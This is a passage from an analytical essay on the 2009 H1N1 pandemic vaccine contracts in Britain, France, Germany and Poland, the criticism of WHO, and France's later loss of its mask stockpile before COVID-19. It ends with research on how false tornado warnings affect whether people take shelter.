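Governments in 2009 were better prepared because they had spent several years planning for H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infected people but killed many of those it did. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the British response, explains the advance purchase agreements that Britain signed in July 2007 with two manufacturers, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter. Each agreement reserved part of the company's production capacity for Britain and took effect when the World Health Organization (WHO)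 declared Phase 6, the top of its pandemic alert scale. Ministers could then order from 30 million doses up to 132 million, enough to give everyone in Britain two. Few companies could make the vaccine and every country would want it at once, so a government without such an agreement risked getting none.

Phase 6 depended on how widely a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people, so a mild virus could trigger the vaccine contracts as easily as a deadly one.

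The new virus, a strain of H1N1 that also came from pigs, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June. Some governments had decided how much vaccine they wanted well before that. On 11 May British ministers agreed to buy enough early vaccine for 45% of the population, and three days later the health secretary told Parliament that he intended to cover everyone. Ministers confirmed the decision to cover everyone in June. French officials signed letters of intent with four manufacturers between 14 May and 5 June.

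At that stage nobody could predict how severe the pandemic would be, and scientists expected each person to need two doses. Hine criticises how the British ministers decided on full coverage, but not the choice itself. They first chose full coverage before officials had set out the options. The scientific advice on coverage dated from October 2007 and concerned bird flu, and nobody asked the government's behavioural scientists how many people would come forward.

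### What the orders bought

*Rapport d'information* (Milon, 2011) presented the findings of France's national audit court to the French Senate. The British figures below come mainly from Hine. The costs cover different things, so they show the scale of each country's spending but not which country spent most wisely.

| Country | Doses ordered | Doses taken in the end | Doses used | Cost | Right to cancel |
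|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 94 million | 44 million | 5.9 million | €383 million for vaccine, €700–760 million for the whole campaign | None |
| United Kingdom | 90 million from GSK, plus an order from Baxter | Just under 35 million from GSK, 5 million from Baxter | Probably under 10 million | £587 million for the whole response, including antiviral drugs | With Baxter only |
| Germany | 50 million | 34 million | About 6 million | About €240 million for the unused doses | Apparently none |
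| Poland | None | None | None | None for vaccine | Not applicable |

Britain's count of doses used is an upper estimate. The Independent reported that Baxter delivered five million doses, and BBC News' *Swine flu vaccine contracts 'lacked get out clauses'* reported that more than 30 million doses were left over.

The French surplus had two main causes. France's 94 million doses were enough to give 47 million people two doses each, but trials in the autumn showed that one dose was enough for most people, which made about 47 million doses unnecessary. Then only 5.4 million people were vaccinated, which accounts for about 41 million more surplus doses. A severe pandemic would have brought many more people to the clinics, but most would still have needed only one dose, so France would still have had tens of millions of doses too many.

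France was also slow to act on the news that one dose was enough. The European Medicines Agency formally accepted a single dose on 20 November, a result that had been highly probable for more than a month. The health ministry did not try to stop deliveries until early January, because it wanted to be ready for a second wave. The audit court thought France should have cancelled 65 million doses instead of 50 million, which would still have left a comfortable margin.

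France had no right to cancel, but it got out of the contracts fairly cheaply. It paid the manufacturers €48.5 million in compensation for the 50 million doses, or about €0.97 each, which was about 13% of the roughly €7.60 it paid for each dose it kept. On the same terms, cancelling the further 15 million would have saved about €100 million. By this rough calculation, France lost more money by hesitating than by lacking a cancellation clause.

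Britain got a worse deal. Its contract with Baxter had a break clause, which lets the buyer cancel or reduce an order, but its contract with GSK did not. In April 2010 GSK agreed to cap its deliveries at just under 35 million doses. This cut the number of doses by more than 60%, but *Department of Health agrees deal with GSK* (Mayor, 2010) reports a saving of only about a third of the order's value. According to the trade publication Pharmafile, the government agreed to spend even that saving on other GSK products, a bird flu vaccine and an antiviral drug.

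### Could governments have obtained better terms?

Hine reports that a break clause with GSK "was not possible". Milon similarly doubts that France could have obtained better terms. The Senate's inquiry looked at several foreign contracts and found nearly identical terms in all except Spain's. Countries with small orders had to accept the same conditions as countries with large ones, which counts against the audit court's view that France lost its bargaining power by wanting so many doses.

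The audit court found no written evidence that France had seriously asked for the option to reduce its orders. The head of Baxter's French subsidiary told the auditors that several of the company's contracts elsewhere combined a minimum purchase with further quantities that depended on how severe the pandemic became. So at least one manufacturer would agree to flexible orders if buyers asked. But GSK, which supplied most of the British vaccine, may well have refused such terms to everyone, and a country that insisted on them could have had to wait longer for its vaccine.

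Hine defends the spending as insurance against a very severe virus. She thinks the complaint about value for money relies heavily on hindsight, and that is fair as far as the number of doses goes. Some people told her that Britain could have ordered less and bought more if necessary. She replies that this ignores how intense the competition for vaccine would have been if the virus had turned deadly.

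But the insurance argument justifies having access to the vaccine more than it justifies paying for all of it whether or not it is needed. Hine accepts this too. She found that the lack of break clauses had put public money at some risk and recommended that future agreements leave the final quantity open.

Governments avoided the main mistake of 1976 by keeping the decision to give the vaccine separate from the decision to make it. Britain vaccinated people at high risk first, then young children. In January 2010, with cases falling, its advisers recommended going no further. The GSK contract, however, tied reserving the vaccine to paying for it. Contract design is one remedy regulators can borrow from this case.

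### Poland, which bought nothing

Ewa Kopacz, Poland's health minister and a doctor, refused to buy the vaccine. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) records the reasons she gave at a Council of Europe hearing. Poland had set money aside for a high-risk group of two million people, but the manufacturers would sell only to the government, at up to two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine, and wanted it to take full responsibility for side effects. Poland's human rights ombudsman threatened her with prosecution, according to The World's *Poland's internal swine flu fight* (2017).

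Her refusal was less absolute than it later looked. According to an American embassy cable from November 2009, published by Scoop as *H1n1 in Poland*, health officials planned to buy four million doses once further tests were complete, enough for two per person in the high-risk group. By January the outbreak had passed its peak in much of Europe, and The Hindu's *Poland refuses H1N1 vaccines* reported that many Poles felt their government had been vindicated.

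The death counts seem to support them. *The Clinical Course of Late Diagnosed Fatal Cases of A (H1N1) Influenza* (2013) gives 182 deaths in Poland by the end of July 2010, or about 5 per million people. France recorded 342, also about 5 per million, and the United Kingdom 457, about 7 per million. These counts cover deaths that doctors attributed to the virus, and the embassy thought Poland's low number of confirmed cases was probably due to limited testing.

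Even with better data, comparing Poland with France would not test the vaccine. Poland vaccinated nobody, and France vaccinated only 8.5% of its people, many of them late in the epidemic. If Poland had given a perfect vaccine to the same share of its people before the epidemic began, without giving priority to those at high risk, it would have prevented about 15 of its 182 recorded deaths. Vaccinating the people most likely to die might have prevented more, but a difference of around 15 deaths could not be distinguished from the effects of other differences between the two countries.

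Poland's experience is better evidence about the virus than Italy's is about Y2K. Italy may have escaped harm because other countries' repairs protected it. Poland had little such protection, since its neighbours vaccinated too few people to slow the epidemic much. The absence of a catastrophe there is therefore good evidence that the virus would not have caused one in similar countries.

This does not show that Kopacz made the better decision in 2009. She did not know how severe the virus would become, and if it had turned deadly that winter, Poland would have been among the last countries to get vaccine. But her objections to the price and the liability terms were sound however severe the virus turned out to be, and other governments had raised some of them before conceding.

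### The charges against WHO

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Council is a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, and the Assembly consists of members of their parliaments. The Assembly appointed Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, to investigate.

In his report of June 2010, Flynn accused WHO and national authorities of wasting large sums and frightening people without good reason. He objected most to secrecy. WHO refused to name the members of the Emergency Committee that had advised it to declare the pandemic, so outsiders could not check whether they had ties to vaccine manufacturers. Flynn feared that confidence in health authorities would collapse, which could be disastrous in a worse pandemic. France's later policy on masks and vaccines makes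 it possible to examine that fear. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted his main criticisms that month in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010).

The medical journal BMJ published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter just as Flynn was finishing. They found that scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it, and that WHO had not published those interests. This was a serious failure of disclosure, but Cohen and Carter did not establish that the payments had changed the guidance or that anyone had declared the pandemic to sell vaccine.

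Wodarg also charged, more specifically, that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had just changed the definition. Until early May 2009, WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then changed the description to say that they could be mild or severe. It insisted that the basic definition had never changed and that the old wording was an error. Flynn was right that changing the wording in the middle of an outbreak, and then denying that the definition had changed, invited suspicion.

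The definition probably affected the orders less than Wodarg supposed. France had signed its letters of intent before WHO declared Phase 6, and British ministers had already announced that they wanted vaccine for everyone. The declaration activated Britain's contracts, but ministers could still choose how much to buy above the minimum. Flynn also reports that Britain, Japan, China and a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be cautious about declaring a pandemic, so not all the pressure on WHO was to declare one.

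Two Canadian doctors quoted in Inside Story offered a less sinister explanation, that WHO had followed its existing plans too rigidly. The French evidence fits this explanation well. Planners in France had prepared for a bird flu pandemic that would kill 91,000 to 210,000 people in the country, and Milon reports that both the Senate inquiry and the audit court found the resulting plan too inflexible for a milder virus. Klaus Stöhr, who led WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said much the same of the international plans, which had always assumed a severe emergency.

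WHO set up its own review committee under Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 vaccination programme. Flynn welcomed the choice because Neustadt and Fineberg had warned in 1978 that panels of influenza experts tend towards groupthink. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It faulted WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, lacking a clear measure of severity, and keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

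The committee was not wholly independent because, as Flynn had complained, some of its members had also sat on the Emergency Committee. But it had far better access than he did, and its criticisms of WHO overlap with his. The accusation that somebody invented the emergency for profit remains unsupported.

### A real pandemic that was mild in Europe

Flynn called the episode "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"* (2010). The phrase conflates whether there was a pandemic, whether it was severe, and whether governments had bought vaccine on sensible terms. His report more carefully describes an influenza of moderate severity that had reached more than 214 countries and territories.

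By any definition based on spread, the pandemic was real. Its severity is harder to establish, because doctors test only a minority of the people whom influenza kills. WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths by August 2010. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) estimated the true toll. It applied a statistical model to weekly death records from 20 countries to find the extra respiratory deaths that rose and fell with the virus, then projected the results to the rest of the world using characteristics such as age structure and the number of doctors. A later review, *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, gives the resulting estimate as 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009, about 7 to 11 times the confirmed count.

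That is close to their estimate for an ordinary influenza season, 148,000 to 249,000 deaths. But the victims were much younger. People under 65 accounted for 62% to 85% of the pandemic's deaths and only 19% in an ordinary season, so roughly three times as many people in that age group died. The pandemic therefore took more years of life than an ordinary season, even though the number of deaths was similar.

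The pandemic killed relatively few people in Europe. The model's estimates of its effect on respiratory deaths in France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom were not reliably different from zero. In *Possible explanations for why some countries were harder hit*, Morales, Paget and Spreeuwenberg (2017) found that age structure explained about 40% of the differences between countries, with higher death rates where more of the population was young. They lacked the data to test whether preparedness had made a difference.

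The vaccine arrived too late to explain why so few Europeans died. Britain began vaccinating on 21 October 2009. By 29 October it had recorded 137 deaths, 30% of the eventual 457, and healthy young children did not start receiving the vaccine until December. France had vaccinated only a million people by the end of November, and its epidemic was over by the time family doctors could start giving the vaccine on 12 January. The vaccine probably saved some lives among people at high risk. But Britain's chief medical officer had warned that as many as 65,000 people could die, and vaccinating a small minority halfway through the epidemic could not have reduced that number to 457.

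England offered antiviral drugs to everyone with symptoms, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gave them mainly to people at high risk. England recorded fewer than 7 deaths per million people and Scotland about 13. Hine warns against direct comparisons because the four countries defined a pandemic death differently. Even if the drugs accounted for the whole difference, England without its wider policy would have had about 700 deaths instead of 342, still far fewer than officials had warned of.

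The 2009 case therefore fits the second of the four explanations for a quiet outcome: the threat was real but smaller than feared. It is a poor example of the preparedness paradox, because preparation is not why the harm was small. Officials also made the gap between the feared and actual harm look worse than it was. The figure of 65,000 deaths was an upper limit for planning, but Flynn's report describes it as what the government expected. Hine noticed a tendency in emergencies to assume the worst case and pay for a response to match, and recommended that ministers decide openly whether to plan for the worst outcome or the most likely one.

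### The harm that Pandemrix did

Most of the vaccine Britain and Germany bought was GSK's Pandemrix. It contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response so that each dose needs less viral material. In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported that some children and teenagers had developed narcolepsy after receiving Pandemrix. Narcolepsy is a lasting disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day, and many patients also lose control of their muscles when they laugh or feel strong emotion.

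Finnish researchers led by Hanna Nohynek reported in 2012 that vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 developed narcolepsy at about 13 times the rate of the unvaccinated. In England, Elizabeth Miller and colleagues estimated in 2013 that there was one extra case per 52,000 to 57,500 doses given to children and teenagers. Publicity may have led to vaccinated children being diagnosed sooner, which would exaggerate the difference, but studies that tried to correct for this still found a higher risk.

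No trial of a few thousand people could have detected such a rare effect. Sencer and Millar had likewise concluded from Guillain-Barré syndrome that some side effects show up only when very large numbers of people have been vaccinated. They also argued that if swine flu had spread in 1976, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed that risk. The same would have been true of Pandemrix in a severe pandemic. In a mild one, a healthy child vaccinated after the peak gained little and faced the same risk of narcolepsy.

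Kopacz refused the vaccine partly because she feared side effects, and Polish children escaped this one, narcolepsy. Nobody knew about it in 2009, so she deserves no credit for foreseeing it, nor do the French and British ministers deserve blame for missing it. The liability terms she rejected did turn out to matter. According to Milon, every manufacturer that supplied France had obtained a government guarantee against claims for defective products unless the company itself was at fault.

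## French mask stockpiles and vaccine uptake after 2009

Flynn feared that the quarrels over the 2009 pandemic would leave Europe less ready for a worse one. France is a good test case because critics there were unusually fierce in attacking the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, and the country had very few usable masks when COVID-19 arrived ten years later. Both houses of parliament, the Assemblée nationale and the Sénat, investigated the shortage and published their reports in December 2020.

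### Bachelot's critics, in 2010 and 2020

Some members of parliament called the 2009 pandemic a "grippette", a little flu. Jean-Christophe Lagarde, who chaired the lower house's inquiry in 2010, declared the vaccination campaign a failure. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he said officials had set up an excessive process so that nobody could fault them. Bachelot asked the Assemblée nationale to judge her policy by the risk as she had assessed it at the time, in effect asking it not to judge her by the outcome. After a referral from the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, police questioned senior officials, including Bachelot's chief of staff, but the matter went no further.

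When Bachelot returned to parliament in July 2020, the inquiry's rapporteur, Éric Ciotti, recalled that people had criticised her for doing too much, and wondered whether the criticism had led her successors to do too little. Jean-Pierre Door, rapporteur of the 2010 inquiry, asked how France could have avoided losing its masks. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020) records her reply that it was rather comic to blame her for a loss of vigilance when she had wanted the country fully armed. She added that she could understand that the mockery had frightened some of her successors.

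Outcome bias can help a decision-maker's reputation as well as hurt it. Bachelot's purchases looked wasteful in 2010 and prudent in 2020, although what she had known in 2009 was the same. The coronavirus pandemic in 2020 also doesn't show that France had needed 94 million doses of influenza vaccine.

### How the masks disappeared

France began stockpiling two kinds of mask in 2005, when it feared H5N1 bird flu and had no vaccine against it. Surgical masks catch the wearer's droplets and were meant for the sick and the people around them. FFP2 masks filter the air the wearer breathes in and were meant for health workers and others exposed to the virus. The target was a billion of each. For surgical masks, planners assumed that up to 30% of the population would fall ill and that each patient would need a box of 50.

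Accounts of the stockpile's peak differ. Didier Houssin, the director-general of health from 2005 to 2011, counted one billion surgical and 700 million FFP2 masks in April 2010. Bachelot puts the total at 2.2 billion, including 500 million she says she added after the pandemic. The ministry's written answers to the Assemblée nationale give only 813 million surgical masks (*Nombre de masques dits chirurgicaux*) and 398 million FFP2 masks (*Nombre de masques dits FFP2*) for the end of 2009. FFP2 masks ordered in July 2009 kept arriving until the end of 2011, which accounts for some of the gap.

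The figures for later years, in millions, come from the Assemblée nationale.

| End of year | Surgical masks held | Surgical masks usable | FFP2 masks held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 730 | 730 | 483 |
| 2013 | 730 | 730 | 380 |
| 2014 | 758 | 758 | 308 |
| 2015 | 734 | 734 | 76 |
| 2016 | 754 | 754 | 0.7 |
| 2017 | 754 | 754 | 0.7 |
| 2018 | 735 | 122 | 0.04 |
| 2019 | 535 | 97 | 0 |

The two kinds of mask disappeared at different times and for different reasons.

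FFP2 masks expired three years after manufacture, a limit later extended to five, so the state could lose its whole stock by not buying more. It destroyed about 830 million expired masks between 2010 and 2016. In early 2012 Jean-Yves Grall, who had succeeded Houssin, proposed in a note to the minister that the state buy no more until 2014. He also warned that a lack of orders could put French mask makers in difficulty. The minister's office agreed to the pause. The state had about 500 million FFP2 masks in store at the time. Health workers had used few in the 2009 pandemic, keeping only 48 million of the 180 million that the state sent out, and in July 2011 the High Council for Public Health, an expert advisory body, had recommended them for fewer occupations. Purchases did not resume before January 2020.

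The council had recommended that the state keep stocks of both kinds of mask. It also said that in an outbreak of a highly dangerous respiratory disease, health workers should consider wearing an FFP2 mask even to enter a suspected patient's room. Officials later relied mainly on a second document, issued by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat in May 2013, which left each employer to decide whether to stock masks for its staff. The health ministry concluded that this applied to hospitals too, and that the state needed to stock masks only for patients and their contacts.

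Francis Delon, who ran the secretariat in 2013, testified that the document had never concerned health workers. His successor, Louis Gautier, shared the ministry's reading. Delon's account is better supported, because the pandemic plans of 2009 and 2011, which nobody had withdrawn, explicitly made the ministry responsible for health workers' masks.

Even under the ministry's interpretation, employers needed to be told about the change. The public hospitals' federation knew of it, but representatives of private hospitals, care homes, laboratories, pharmacists and independent doctors said they had never heard of it. The head of the private hospitals' federation said he would gladly have bought 50,000 masks for €50,000, enough for between a week and a month of a pandemic. The regional health agencies had no instructions to check anyone's stock. In February 2020, they reported that hospitals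 in three regions had less than 15 days' supply.

### The surgical masks and the missing replacement order

France maintained its stockpile of surgical masks for much longer. Grall ordered 100 million between 2011 and 2013 and was still aiming for a billion. France also kept a large stock of antiviral drugs. In 2011 the High Council offered a choice between a stock for 20% to 30% of the population and a smaller one with later top-ups, and the state chose the larger. It still held 303 million units at the end of 2015. Officials made these choices within three years of the ridicule, which suggests that it had not made them afraid to stockpile.

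The state's commitment to the stockpile was weaker than the steady total of about 750 million masks suggests. Most of the masks dated from the early 2000s and had no expiry date, so keeping them required no new decision and little new money. The Sénat found that the state acquired no surgical masks between July 2013 and July 2019.

In 2014 a new European standard set a limit on bacteria in surgical masks. The ministry formally asked for tests of the undated masks in April 2017, and the results came back in September 2018. Most samples failed, and officials wrote off all 613 million masks. François Bourdillon, who ran the public health agency, warned the new director-general of health, Jérôme Salomon, that France no longer had the means to protect itself against a pandemic.

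Salomon ordered 50 million new masks, and 50 million more if savings on vaccine contracts allowed. The first 50 million would not have replaced the 63 million about to expire. His directorate had already written in June that a target of a billion masks was "no longer justified". Bourdillon's agency then took until July 2019 to place the order. On 24 January 2020, the minister, Agnès Buzyn, learned how small the stock was.

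A fire at a chemical plant in Rouen in September 2019 interrupted work at the nearby incinerator and left about 360 million of the condemned masks unburned. Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, told the Sénat that tests in April 2020 had shown they still filtered almost as well as when new. The state released some for non-medical use. Much of the shortage therefore arose because officials applied a stricter standard to old masks without arranging to replace them.

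There was some sense in the small order. Officials wanted a modest "buffer" of masks and production capacity reserved with manufacturers, so that they would stop paying for huge stocks that expired all at once. This resembles the flexible vaccine contracts that France had lacked in 2009. But the plan depended on manufacturers being able to supply enough masks. When the directorate asked them about their capacity through their trade association, only one company replied. It could make 8.2 million masks a month after twelve weeks' notice, with 15% of its output for France, or about 1.2 million a month. At that rate, a billion masks would have taken 68 years. Salomon had set the size of the order before he received this reply, and he did not increase it afterwards.

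By February 2020 France had 162 million usable surgical masks, 44 million of them for children. It eventually contracted for 4.7 billion masks of both kinds. Even the 2010 stockpile would not have lasted through the epidemic, but it would have protected health workers in the weeks before the first orders arrived from Asia.

### The end of EPRUS

In 2007 France created a small agency, EPRUS, to manage its emergency stocks and a reserve of health workers. The Cour des comptes judged in 2010 that EPRUS had on the whole performed well in its first emergency, the 2009 pandemic. In 2016 the government merged it into a new public health agency, Santé publique France. Its thirty or so staff, some of them military logistics specialists, joined about 600 people, mostly researchers. Senator Francis Delattre had warned in 2015 that EPRUS might get lost in the larger agency. In March 2020 the government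 had to set up a separate unit to find, buy and transport masks.

The EPRUS merger probably slowed the response, but it can't explain most of the loss. The total value of the emergency stocks fell from €992 million at the end of 2010 to €472 million at the end of 2014, so more than half of it was lost before the merger. The crisis team also shrank only temporarily, from 34 people in 2016 to 27 in 2017, and had 34 again in 2019.

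### Did ridicule cause the decline?

Houssin testified that the "violent criticism of 2010" played a major role in weakening French preparation for pandemics (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Didier Houssin, ancien directeur général de la Santé*, 2020). Delon said that successive ministers came to see less political risk in doing too little than in doing too much. Xavier Bertrand, who was health minister before Bachelot and again after her, from November 2010, recalled a feeling after the pandemic that "we" had done too much at great expense, and that it was time to save money.

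Bertrand's account is the most valuable of the three because he was in office when the retreat began, whereas Houssin had directed the response that people ridiculed and Delon was describing other people's motives. But Bertrand denied having reduced the number of masks, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that he dated the real change to May 2013, after he had left office. Houssin was less categorical when deputies asked him about the masks. He listed the attacks first, then scientific doubt about whether masks worked, tight budgets, and the steady arrival of other emergencies.

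Other witnesses hardly mentioned the ridicule. Touraine and Buzyn cited the changes of doctrine. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Bourdillon told deputies many of those involved in the decisions did not really believe in masks for the general public, and that William Dab, director-general of health until 2005, blamed the general weakness of public health in France. Claire Landais, who headed the defence and security secretariat from 2018, pointed to the terrorist attacks of 2015, which dominated emergency planning for the next three or four years.

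Budgets and ridicule are not wholly separate causes, because every health system has to cut something and a widely ridiculed stockpile is an easy choice. Bertrand's recollection links the two in this way. But Santé publique France and the bodies that preceded it lost 20% of their staff after 2010, including people in disease surveillance and health education, which nobody had mocked, so some reduction in the mask budget would probably have come even without the ridicule.

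The documents contain little evidence that officials feared a second scandal over buying too much. Grall based the 2012 note on a full warehouse, low mask use and expert advice. Low use in 2009 was evidence of what health workers would wear, so acting on it was partly learning from the pandemic. The Sénat suspected a budgetary motive for the narrow reading of the 2013 document.

The small order of 2018 is the best documented decision, and in this case Salomon was worried about people noticing that France had too few masks, rather than too many. A panel of experts under the infectious disease specialist Jean-Paul Stahl had drafted a report that could be read as recommending a stock of a billion masks. In February 2019 Salomon wrote to Bourdillon that this was risky, since the state would appear to have ignored its own experts, and that he wanted to avoid hasty decisions that might cause difficulties,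 "including budgetary ones". The published version gave a billion as the number of masks needed but dropped the suggestion that the state should store them. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the health directorate denied having put pressure on the experts.

Ridicule is a more plausible cause of the neglect of planning. The government held pandemic exercises in 2005, 2006, 2008, 2009 and 2013, but none after that, and it last updated the influenza plan in 2011. The technical explanations for the loss of the masks don't apply here, because exercises cost little and don't expire, and no expert body had advised against them. The lapse fits a loss of political interest. Houssin says that ministries more or less abandoned joint planning, partly because critics thought the government had already done too much. Terrorism, the competing explanation, became the overriding priority only in 2015,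 after the lapse had begun.

Even here the evidence is mixed. The government revised its plan in 2011, after the mockery, and between 2014 and 2016 officials moved the emergency stocks to a secure central warehouse with controlled temperature and humidity, which suggests they had not given up on preparation. Houssin said in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pr Didier Houssin : « Oublieuse mémoire de santé publique !»* (2020) that France had learned some of the lessons of 2009.

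The French state still took the danger seriously, and its defence reviews of 2013 and 2017 both listed a new pandemic among the main threats. Any loss of credibility took the form of weaker support for funding and practising preparations. The Assemblée nationale suggests that preparation also weakened because France had handled a series of health emergencies well, which persuaded officials that they were still well prepared.

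### Vaccine confidence before and after the pandemic

Public opinion about vaccines changed much faster than the mask stockpile did. France's national health survey asked thousands of adults by telephone whether they favoured vaccination in general. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues reported in 2013 that fewer than 10% were unfavourable in 2000 and 2005, but 38% were in 2010. By 2016 about 75% were favourable, still well below the 2005 level. In a 67-country survey that Heidi Larson and colleagues published in 2016, 41% of French respondents disagreed that vaccines were safe, compared with an average of 13%.

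People acted on these doubts, at least with influenza. Seasonal vaccination among people aged 65 and over fell from about 64% in the winter of 2009–10 to 56% a year later and about 51% in 2015–16. Parents did not turn away from childhood vaccines to the same extent. Some of these were compulsory, but about 90% of two-year-olds also continued to receive a first dose of the measles vaccine, which was not.

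Neither of two other controversies explains the fall in trust by itself. In 1998 the government suspended hepatitis B vaccination in schools because of fears that the vaccine caused multiple sclerosis, which most later studies did not support. The controversy may have made people more ready to doubt vaccines, but hostility was still below 10% in 2005. The scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' hearts, became national news in late 2010, after interviewers had finished that year's survey in July or earlier. It may help explain why trust recovered so slowly.

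The pandemic campaign is therefore the most likely cause of the jump, though not necessarily because people thought the government had overspent. Most French people had already declined the vaccine when the ministry began cancelling orders in January 2010. Many thought the disease was mild or distrusted a vaccine produced so quickly. The surveys can't separate those doubts from anger about waste, and only the anger would count as a loss of credibility.

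### Britain, which also bought too much

Buying too much vaccine does not by itself drive people away from vaccination. Britain also used only a small fraction of the pandemic vaccine it had ordered, yet uptake of the seasonal flu vaccine there barely changed. In England, about 72% of people aged 65 and over had the seasonal vaccine in 2009–10, 73% the next winter and 71% in 2015–16.

Britain and France differed in ways that might have affected uptake. British family doctors gave the pandemic vaccine from the start, while the French government set up special centres and did not bring in family doctors until January. The debate was also calmer in Britain, and Hine's official review largely defended the government. A comparison of only two countries cannot show which difference protected British uptake.

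Britain's government faced much less ridicule than France's, but it also let its emergency stocks run down. The Guardian calculated in April 2020 that their value had fallen by about 40% in six years. The value of France's stocks fell by about 66% between the end of 2014 and the end of 2019. The two stockpiles held different things, so the gap between those percentages means little. Still, Britain's decline suggests that France would have lost a good part of its stocks even if nobody had laughed at Bachelot.

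## How people respond to false weather warnings and to spending on prevention

Tornado warnings offer far more cases than the French and British purchases of pandemic vaccine, because American forecasters issue them constantly and about three in four are false alarms. Sheltering can't stop a tornado, so when none arrives, nobody has to wonder whether the precaution prevented it, a question that complicated the cases of Y2K and influenza. This makes tornado warnings a good test of the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. They can't test the preparedness paradox itself, because sheltering doesn't prevent the tornado.

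Three in four warnings are false, but that does not make sheltering a mistake, because the protection it gives when a warning is right can justify sheltering for the false ones too. People may still stop sheltering after so many false alarms.

### False alarms and tornado casualties

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of an area's warnings that no tornado followed. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after a regression allowed for differences such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by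 14% to 32%.

These effects are large, but casualties measure behaviour only indirectly. The records don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, and such storms could be more dangerous for reasons the regression didn't control for.

Even if the effect is real, issuing fewer warnings would save no lives. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms, but it also misses more tornadoes and gives people less time, and Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have nevertheless adopted a stricter threshold, and that Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms.

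### What people say they did

Surveys measure behaviour more directly, but their results conflict. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. They estimated that people in counties with a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

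These people seemed unaware of how common false alarms were in their area. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual false alarm ratio in most areas was above 50%. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, the actual ratio did not predict what people believed. People may react to a few disappointing alarms without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

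Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. The surveys were probably large enough to detect an effect. The published figures imply that a ten-point rise in the ratio would have changed the odds of acting by somewhere between a 6% fall and a 15% rise. That range excludes the 18% fall in the earlier survey, so the two results conflict.

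Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent warning, while many of Lim's respondents may have been remembering a much older one. False alarm ratios in the south-east were also uniformly high, averaging 87%, and almost a third of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. If people stop reacting to extra false alarms once most warnings are false, a survey there would find little effect from differences in the ratio.

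Lim and colleagues found that people who believed false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to have taken action. They call this counterintuitive, but taking action may have led to the belief, since people who sheltered from a tornado that never came have a false alarm to remember.

The same surveys asked how people felt after a false alarm. Relief and gratitude rose sharply, fear fell, and anger did not change. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. There is little sign here that people felt cheated, though they may have given answers that made them look good.

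Evacuating for a hurricane is far more disruptive than sheltering in a cupboard for an hour, but studies of evacuations have also found little evidence of a cry-wolf effect. In a talk published by the University of Delaware (1998), the geographer Kirstin Dow described how hurricanes Bertha and Fran prompted evacuations of the South Carolina coast in 1996. Forecasts showed both approaching the state, but they came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and her co-author Susan Cutter found that the false alarm did not significantly affect people's decisions about evacuating again. LeClerc, whose experiments on warnings are described below, cites an earlier review of hurricane studies which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

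Two false alarms in one season are weak evidence of how people would respond to ten. South Carolina's residents could also see that the danger was real, because the hurricanes hit neighboring North Carolina. People rarely have such a comparison when a vaccine goes unused or a computer keeps working.

When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning issued without good reason, including a few who thought forecasters had lied. Forecasters probably lose less credibility with people who regard wrong warnings as honest mistakes.

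### Putting a probability in the warning

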